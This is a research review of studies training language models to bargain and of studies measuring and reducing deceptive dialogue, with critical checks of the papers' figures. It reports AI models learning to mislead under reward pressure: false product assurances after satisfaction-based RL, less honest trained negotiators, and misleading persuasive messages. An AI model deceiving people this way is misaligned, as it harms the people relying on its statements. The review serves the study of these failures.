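Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, trained smaller Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, to play both buyer and seller. They used the same Amazon listings, along with the Craigslist advertisements that He and colleagues collected in 2018. They had DeepSeek-R1 negotiate with itself, filtered the results and trained the Qwen models to reproduce each turn. They did not use the human dialogues about the Craigslist advertisements.

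Synthetic demonstrations like these are easy to produce in large numbers and already use the format that the simulator requires. But by imitating them, the Qwen models learned how DeepSeek-R1 bargains when its prompt includes expert advice, such as opening aggressively and making smaller and smaller concessions. A KL penalty towards such an imitation baseline discourages a model from departing from that style, whether or not people bargain that way.

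In the second stage, the researchers trained the models against a fixed partner, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, using GRPO with a KL penalty for moving away from the imitation model. They then tested the models at each stage on 400 negotiations in which a profitable deal was possible and 400 in which it was not. The table shows the results against GPT-4.1 when a deal was possible. The surplus share covers completed deals only.

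| Model and role | Surplus share: original | After imitation | After RL | Deals: original | After imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer | 22.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% | 70.0% | 86.3% | 69.8% |
| 8B seller | 32.5% | 60.6% | 31.7% | 80.0% | 70.3% | 78.3% |
| 14B buyer | 23.3% | 44.8% | 22.0% | 97.3% | 71.8% | 95.5% |
| 14B seller | 39.4% | 58.0% | 40.2% | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |

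The paper's text gives the original 8B buyer a deal rate of 53.5%, but its full results give 70.0%, which fits the 16-point rise the paper reports after imitation.

Facebook's imitation model had been too willing to compromise, whereas these imitation models held out for better terms. Imitation alone does not make a model a soft bargainer, and much depends on whose bargaining it copies. The gains also carried over to o3-mini, an OpenAI model that had no part in the training. Against it, the 8B buyer's surplus share rose from 11.2% to 36.1% overall, and from 1.8% to 31.5% in the fifth of negotiations where its spending limit was lowest. Bergemann and colleagues infer that the models had learned to adjust their offers to an item's value instead of memorising prices. But because they held out, three of the four agents closed fewer deals with GPT-4.1, and the 14B seller closed fewer than half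 of the negotiations it could have.

After RL, the surplus shares in all four rows returned to roughly where they had been before imitation.

### Why the gains disappeared

The RL reward was

reward = 0.5 × valid format + 0.5 × code that runs + 0.5 × consistent offers + surplus share

Each term lies between 0 and 1. The last is zero if the agent makes no deal or makes one at a loss.

A seller who can't profitably sell a laptop for less than $1,100 should walk away from a buyer who will pay at most $850. Walking away earns nothing from the surplus term, but neither does selling for $850, at a loss of $250. Both choices can still earn the full 1.5 points from the other terms, so RL doesn't favour walking away. When a profitable deal is possible, however, accepting earns more than leaving, so an agent can acquire a habit of accepting. The reward doesn't correct that habit when every possible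 deal is bad.

The 8B seller's results fit this explanation. When no profitable deal was possible, the original model still made a deal with GPT-4.1 in 4.0% of negotiations. Imitation reduced this rate to 0.5%, and RL brought it back to 4.0%. Against o3-mini, the rate after RL was 6.5%, higher than before any training. The 14B seller hardly ever made such deals at any stage. The 30B buyer's reward did distinguish between making an unprofitable deal and walking away. A buyer with a budget of $850 would score −1 for paying $1,100 and 0 for walking away.

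Bergemann and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain the loss of surplus. Any profitable deal earns something and a failed negotiation earns nothing, so RL favours closing deals over holding out. We can check this by multiplying the deal rate by the surplus share, as the researchers do when they rank other models. The product is roughly the share of all available surplus that an agent captures. For the 14B seller, it rose from 29% after imitation to 40% after RL, so RL did increase the outcome it rewarded.

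In the other three cases it fell, from 35% to 14% for the 8B buyer, from 43% to 25% for the 8B seller, and from 32% to 21% for the 14B buyer. The 8B buyer made fewer deals and got worse terms. A reward that includes surplus share should have favoured the imitation models in all three cases, so a bias towards closing deals cannot be the whole explanation.

An agent can get good terms and still close deals often. Bergemann and colleagues also ran a tournament of five existing models, in which OpenAI's o3 had the highest surplus share and the highest deal rate in each role. As a seller, it opened at about three times its minimum price on average, then conceded quickly. Tabacof and Joglekar penalised failed negotiations more heavily than the worst possible deal, which should push an agent even harder towards closing. Yet their smallest seller got better terms and closed fewer deals.

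Something may also have gone wrong in the RL stage. Bergemann and colleagues report in an appendix that the models spent the first 20 steps learning to produce valid commands, and that their rate of loss-making deals then fell from over 30% to under 5%. Imitation should already have taught them both, and in the tests the imitation models accepted loss-making deals at most 1.25% of the time. The paper does not explain the difference. Without results from intermediate points in training, we can't tell whether RL gradually removed the imitated strategy because of the reward or the models lost it early for some other reason.

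*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that RL caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but it measured how well models kept abilities outside the task they were trained on. The Qwen negotiators lost a strategy for the same task that RL was supposed to improve, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

### What the two studies show about starting points

The agent trained without demonstrations improved enormously, while those trained with them ended up where they started, but the studies differ in too many other ways to show that demonstrations get in the way. The buyer trained without demonstrations was a larger model, had no KL penalty, played only one role, practised against a copy of the original model and lost points for bad deals. Any of these differences could have mattered more than whether training began with demonstrations.

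Training settings alone can change the result. Tabacof and Joglekar tripled the learning rate for their 4.5-billion-parameter seller and trained it for about half as many steps. Its gain over the untrained model rose from 0.023 to 0.089, on a scale from −0.3 to 1. A researcher who had tried only the lower rate might have concluded that this model could barely learn to negotiate.

It is safer to conclude only that a general-purpose chat model can learn to bargain hard with other programs without training on example negotiations, and that RL can erase a strategy that a model learned by imitation, even with a KL penalty. Testing whether demonstrations help would require training the same model with and without them, using the same reward and negotiating partner. A third version trained on human dialogues would show whether human examples do anything that examples from DeepSeek-R1 cannot.

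### Later training studies

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) tested whether the words matter in price bargaining. They trained Qwen3-8B without demonstrations, using bargaining profit as the reward and a KL penalty for diverging from the original model. In their game, both players submit a price and a message at the same time, and they trade at the midpoint of the two prices once the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's price.

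When the buyer knew the seller's lowest acceptable price but the seller did not know the buyer's limit, the trained buyer lowered the final price by 22% of the available surplus. Without messages, it lowered the price by 1%. A trained seller kept its higher price without messages, but its deal rate fell from 63% to 2.5%. These results make it more plausible that the 30B buyer's messages contributed to its success. A judging model rated the trained agents' messages as less honest.

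Those agents could also harm their partners. In one version, the trained seller's average price was higher than the most the untrained buyer should have paid, so the buyer lost money. The 30B buyer could not cause its practice partner a loss like this, because the program blocked any sale below cost. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained one model in both roles against itself, it closed fewer deals than before, and the two sides' combined gain fell.

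In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) extended their earlier method to a seller with several potential buyers. The seller talks to each buyer separately and has too few messages to bargain fully with all of them. Existing models tended to focus on whoever made the highest early bid. Through RL on the profit from the sale, the seller learned to question other buyers and find those with larger budgets, so part of its gain came from choosing a better buyer.

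Ambitious opening offers also appeared in Tabacof and Joglekar's experiments, where contracts had several terms, such as price and a service plan. At the higher learning rate, their two largest sellers learned to propose specific terms in their first message in 77% and almost 100% of negotiations, while untrained sellers did so in at most 26%. These opening terms were better for the seller than those of the final deals. The researchers say they can't tell whether the openings caused the sellers' gains.

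### Tests with people

All of these trained agents bargained only with other programs. Bergemann and colleagues say people may negotiate quite differently and suggest testing their system with human partners.

The closest test with people is *PieArena* (2026), in which students negotiated with language-model agents as part of a course. They reached a deal in 92.1% of 89 sessions held in class and 92.7% of 55 sessions in a take-home assignment. Both rates are far above the 57% that Facebook's most heavily optimised agent reached with people. But the agents in *PieArena* relied on scaffolding (prompts and code around a model) rather than RL training to maximise their own surplus. Students completing coursework may also be less likely to walk away than someone selling their own belongings. Bergemann and colleagues mention another agent, FishBargain, which its developers tested with real sellers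 on the online marketplace Xianyu, but it also leaves the language model's weights unchanged.

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) gives a reason to expect different results with people. When people and language models played the same bargaining game, people made concessions out of a sense of fairness, while the models bargained cautiously and accepted most offers. The total gains could look similar even when the strategies were very different. When the 30B buyer offered $10 for a $70 cologne, the simulated seller apologised and kept negotiating, but a human seller might have stopped replying.

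## Deception: what the baseline carries and what the reward changes

A negotiator can mislead without saying anything false. When Facebook's 2017 agents feigned interest in worthless items, they never stated what the items were worth, so a count of false statements would have missed the tactic. Such a count can also include honest mistakes, which Liao and colleagues' GPT-4 check grouped with lies. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) looked instead at what the listener comes to believe. They compared language models in four kinds of conversation, then trained one model to mislead less.

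### Scoring the listener's beliefs

In each conversation, one model is the speaker and another is the listener. A third model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it. The speaker has private information and something to gain from persuasion:

- A seller tries to get a buyer to come and see a house.
- A nutritionist recommends ways for a patient to have more energy.
- A charity worker asks for a donation of up to $2.
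- Two players divide items in Deal or No Deal.

The listener was not told to be suspicious. The eight speakers were GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Gemma 2 27B, a Mistral model and four versions of Llama 3.1. Two of the Llama models were base models, trained only to predict text. The other two were the instruction-tuned versions of the same models, and all the non-Llama models had also had this kind of training.

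The house has five features that can each be true or false, such as having a garage. A model estimates which of them the buyer believes at each point, and the researchers calculate

belief misalignment = (wrong beliefs at the end − wrong beliefs at the start) ÷ number of speaker's messages

In one of the paper's examples, the house is big, is in a quiet area and has a backyard, but it has no garage or basement. The buyer starts by believing it has all five features, so two beliefs are wrong. The seller describes every feature truthfully, and the buyer finishes with no wrong beliefs. The paper counts three messages, so the score is (0 − 2) ÷ 3 = −0.67. If the seller had left the buyer with three wrong beliefs, the score would have been 0.33.

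The researchers then rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1. Raw scores for the house task generally lie between −1 and 0.5, so if the rescaling is linear, a conversation that leaves the buyer as well informed as before scores 0.67. The average for this task is 0.42, so the typical buyer would have finished closer to the truth than they started.

### Does the score measure deception?

Twenty people rated how deceptive the speaker was in 60 of the dialogues. Belief misalignment correlated at 0.79 with their ratings, compared with 0.61 for the count of false statements. A measure of how much the listener's beliefs changed, in any direction, reached 0.74. Sixty dialogues are too few to show that belief misalignment is better than this second belief measure, but both did better than all three measures that judge individual messages.

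Abdulhai and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a charity worker who never mentions that the charity lacks an established team and has not yet helped 100 children. The judge finds no deceptive message, but belief misalignment is 0.25, which the researchers attribute to these omissions. Their record of the donor's beliefs does not support that explanation. The donor held both false beliefs before the conversation, and the formula counts only changes in belief, so leaving them uncorrected adds nothing to the score. The increase comes from two new errors. By the end, the donor believes the charity has high overheads and no longer believes it plans a kitchen in Kenya, although the worker described the kitchen accurately and at length. The model that estimates beliefs probably made a mistake.

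In the house task, five of the eight models also scored higher on belief misalignment when told to be honest than when told to lie. The largest instruction-tuned Llama scored 0.75 when told to be honest and 0.47 when told to lie. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that models told to be truthful may overcompensate with caveats. The score may also often reflect something other than deception, such as how clearly the speaker covers the five features.

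### What the 26% and the 43% count

The paper's headline findings are that models deceive in about 26% of dialogue turns under ordinary instructions, and that models trained with human feedback show deception "at a rate of 43% on average". The two figures appear to come from different measures, so they probably don't show that human feedback raises deception from 26% to 43%.

The first figure matches the average share of the speaker's messages that the judge labelled deceptive across all four tasks. That share ranges from 12% in the nutritionist task to 40% in Deal or No Deal. The second figure matches the average belief misalignment across the same tasks, 0.43, which is not a share. On their project page, Abdulhai and colleagues describe it as a distance, "43% away from the truth on average", but the rescaling makes that description doubtful also. The two measures rank the tasks differently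 too. Deal or No Deal has the highest share of deceptive messages but the lowest belief misalignment.

The paper's per-model results average 0.41 for the six models with further training and 0.43 for the two base models, so the 43% is also not specific to models trained with human feedback.

### Base models and human approval

A fairer comparison pairs each base Llama with its instruction-tuned version. The table shows belief misalignment under ordinary instructions.

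| Task | 8B base | 8B tuned | 70B base | 70B tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Nutrition | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Charity | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Deal or No Deal | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Tuning raised the deception score for the house seller at both model sizes and lowered it for the nutritionist and the charity worker. According to the paper, tuned models often become more deceptive in Deal or No Deal too, but in these figures the smaller model's score fell and the larger model's did not change. The researchers suggest that the 70B base model may have scored low as a house seller because it could not fully engage with the strategy of selling. If so, its apparent honesty came partly from a lack of skill.

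Instruction tuning combines several kinds of training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of human approval. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to isolating it by comparing a shopping assistant based on Llama-3-8B before and after RL that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The customer wants a particular feature at the lowest price, and the assistant can see product details that the customer can't.

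When the cheapest product lacked the feature, the assistant claimed otherwise in 11.8% of cases before RL and 67.9% after. When the assistant had no information about the feature, false assurances rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. It had become less likely to report the facts, although its answers to separate multiple-choice questions suggested that it was not much more confused about them. A disappointed customer gives a poor rating, so a reward based on immediate approval can favour a false "yes".

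Models tuned this way can also mislead when they bargain, even before anyone trains them to seek profit. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had a judging model rate honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful even against the agent's own interest). Five recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 when they knew the other side's limit but the other side didn't know theirs. A score of 1 means "misleading but technically true", while a negotiator who simply keeps their limit private would score 2.

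### Adding a penalty for deception

Abdulhai and colleagues tried to reduce deception in the house task by changing the reward. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate dialogues generated by other language models, then ran RL over whole conversations. In the full version, the reward at the end combined the seller's task score with a penalty based on belief misalignment, while other versions used only one of the two. Training also included a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01. According to the main text, training started from the base model, but an appendix lists an instruction-tuned one.

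The team compared several RL algorithms, including KTO, which learns from outputs marked as desirable or undesirable, and PPO, which limits how much each update can change the model's choices.

| Model | Task score | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Instruction-tuned | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Imitation of filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO, task score only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
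| KTO, deception penalty only | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| KTO, both | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| REINFORCE, deception penalty only | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| PPO, deception penalty only | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The reported 77.6% reduction is the fall from 0.49 for the instruction-tuned model to 0.11 for PPO. PPO's score is also 74% lower than the base model's and 70% lower than the imitation model's. These percentages assume that zero on the rescaled measure means no deception, which it probably doesn't, so the order of the models is more informative than the size of the reduction.

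The researchers say PPO achieved this without a significant loss in task performance, but its task score was about a quarter lower than the instruction-tuned model's. Something in the RL training other than the penalty may have caused the drop, because KTO lost just as much when it was rewarded only for the task score. Some loss would also be reasonable, because the researchers designed the houses not to fully match the buyers' preferences, so an honest seller should sometimes fail to persuade.

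Imitating a filtered set of dialogues reduced belief misalignment to 0.25 with no loss of task score. Choosing better examples may therefore provide much of the benefit. Similarly, Cicero's honesty about its orders depended on how its developers labelled human messages.

PPO could have improved the seller's score without making the seller more honest, because the formula divides by the number of messages. A seller that corrects two false beliefs in one message scores −2, while one that takes four messages to correct them scores −0.5 (lower is better). Training could therefore have favoured short lists of facts. The paper does not report how long the trained seller's conversations were, and no people talked to that seller.

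### Competing for buyers, votes and likes

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested rewards that depend only on winning over an audience. They had Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

For each source, the model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people chose between them. GPT-4o-mini played all 20, using short character sketches, including one of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. One method trained the model to imitate the message that the majority preferred. The other also trained it to predict the simulated people's comments. GPT-4o then checked messages about 1,024 new sources in each task for problems. The table shows how often it found them.

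| Problem | Qwen: before | Qwen: winners | Qwen: winners and comments | Llama: before | Llama: winners | Llama: winners and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Populist language in elections | 26.7% | 30.0% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 24.5% | 25.0% |
| Unsupported figures in elections | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
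| Unsafe encouragement in posts | 1.6% | 1.7% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| Unsupported figures in posts | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |

El and Zou call unsupported figures "disinformation", but their check detects only numbers that are not in the source. In one case, a trained model wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people, while the article reported at least 78 deaths.

Most problems became more common after training, but the relative figures in the abstract can make the increases sound larger than they are. A "14.0% rise in deceptive marketing" is an increase from about 23 misleading pitches in 1,024 to about 27. The abstract pairs this with a 6.3% gain in sales, meaning the trained model won 56.3% of head-to-head comparisons with the original, but the two figures come from different training methods. The election figures combine gains from Llama with problems from Qwen.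 Only the social media figures, a 7.5% gain in engagement and 188.6% more disinformation, describe a single model.

Winning and misleading are also less closely linked than the title suggests. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading even though their win rate barely rose. When the researchers replaced the audience's character sketches with demographic profiles, Qwen's sales gains were much larger, but misrepresentation rose by less than a tenth. With that audience, unsupported figures in election messages did not increase on average, although populist language and misrepresentation still did.

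Some of the increase may come from fine-tuning itself. Choosing the better of two messages can at most double how often a problem appears in the training examples, but unsupported figures in Qwen's posts nearly tripled under the second method. The study did not include a model trained on randomly chosen messages, which would have shown how much the audience's preferences contributed.

El and Zou did test one result with people. In 925 choices between pitches for 49 products, 38 participants preferred the trained Llama's version 56.2% of the time, almost exactly the rate the simulation had predicted. This shows that the gain in appeal carried over to people, but not that the misleading pitches accounted for it, or that anyone came to believe something false.

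### The optimiser and the reward

Abdulhai and colleagues' KTO runs most clearly separate the effect of optimisation from the effect of the chosen reward. With the same algorithm, belief misalignment was 0.44 when the reward was the task score and 0.28 when it was the deception penalty. RL therefore doesn't inevitably make a model more misleading. The comparison is weaker evidence on whether rewarding success causes deception, because the run rewarded for task success got worse at the task. El and Zou's models did become more persuasive, usually with more misleading content, but none was trained with a reward for honesty.

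When Miceli-Barone and colleagues rewarded only profit, the trained buyer's honesty score fell by 0.35 points on the four-point scale, and the seller's by up to 0.72. Their KL penalty did not prevent this, perhaps because the starting model was not strongly inclined to honesty. The evidence comes from one 8-billion-parameter model and two judging models, whose scores differed but changed in the same direction.

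*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) compares opposite rewards on the same benchmark. The models act as customer-service agents for companies that would profit from denying customers something they are owed, such as a refund. Before each conversation, the model is asked a neutral question to check that it knows what the customer is owed, so a later denial is unlikely to be an honest mistake. Training for honesty significantly reduced lying, but no reward that favoured the business increased it beyond noise.

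One possible reason is that the simulated customers could look up the company's policy and their own records. El and Zou's audience saw only the competing messages, and Abdulhai and colleagues assumed a listener who takes nearly every stated fact as true. Deception is more likely to earn reward when the listener can't check what the model says. El and Zou note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrication, so training on users' feedback might produce less of it.
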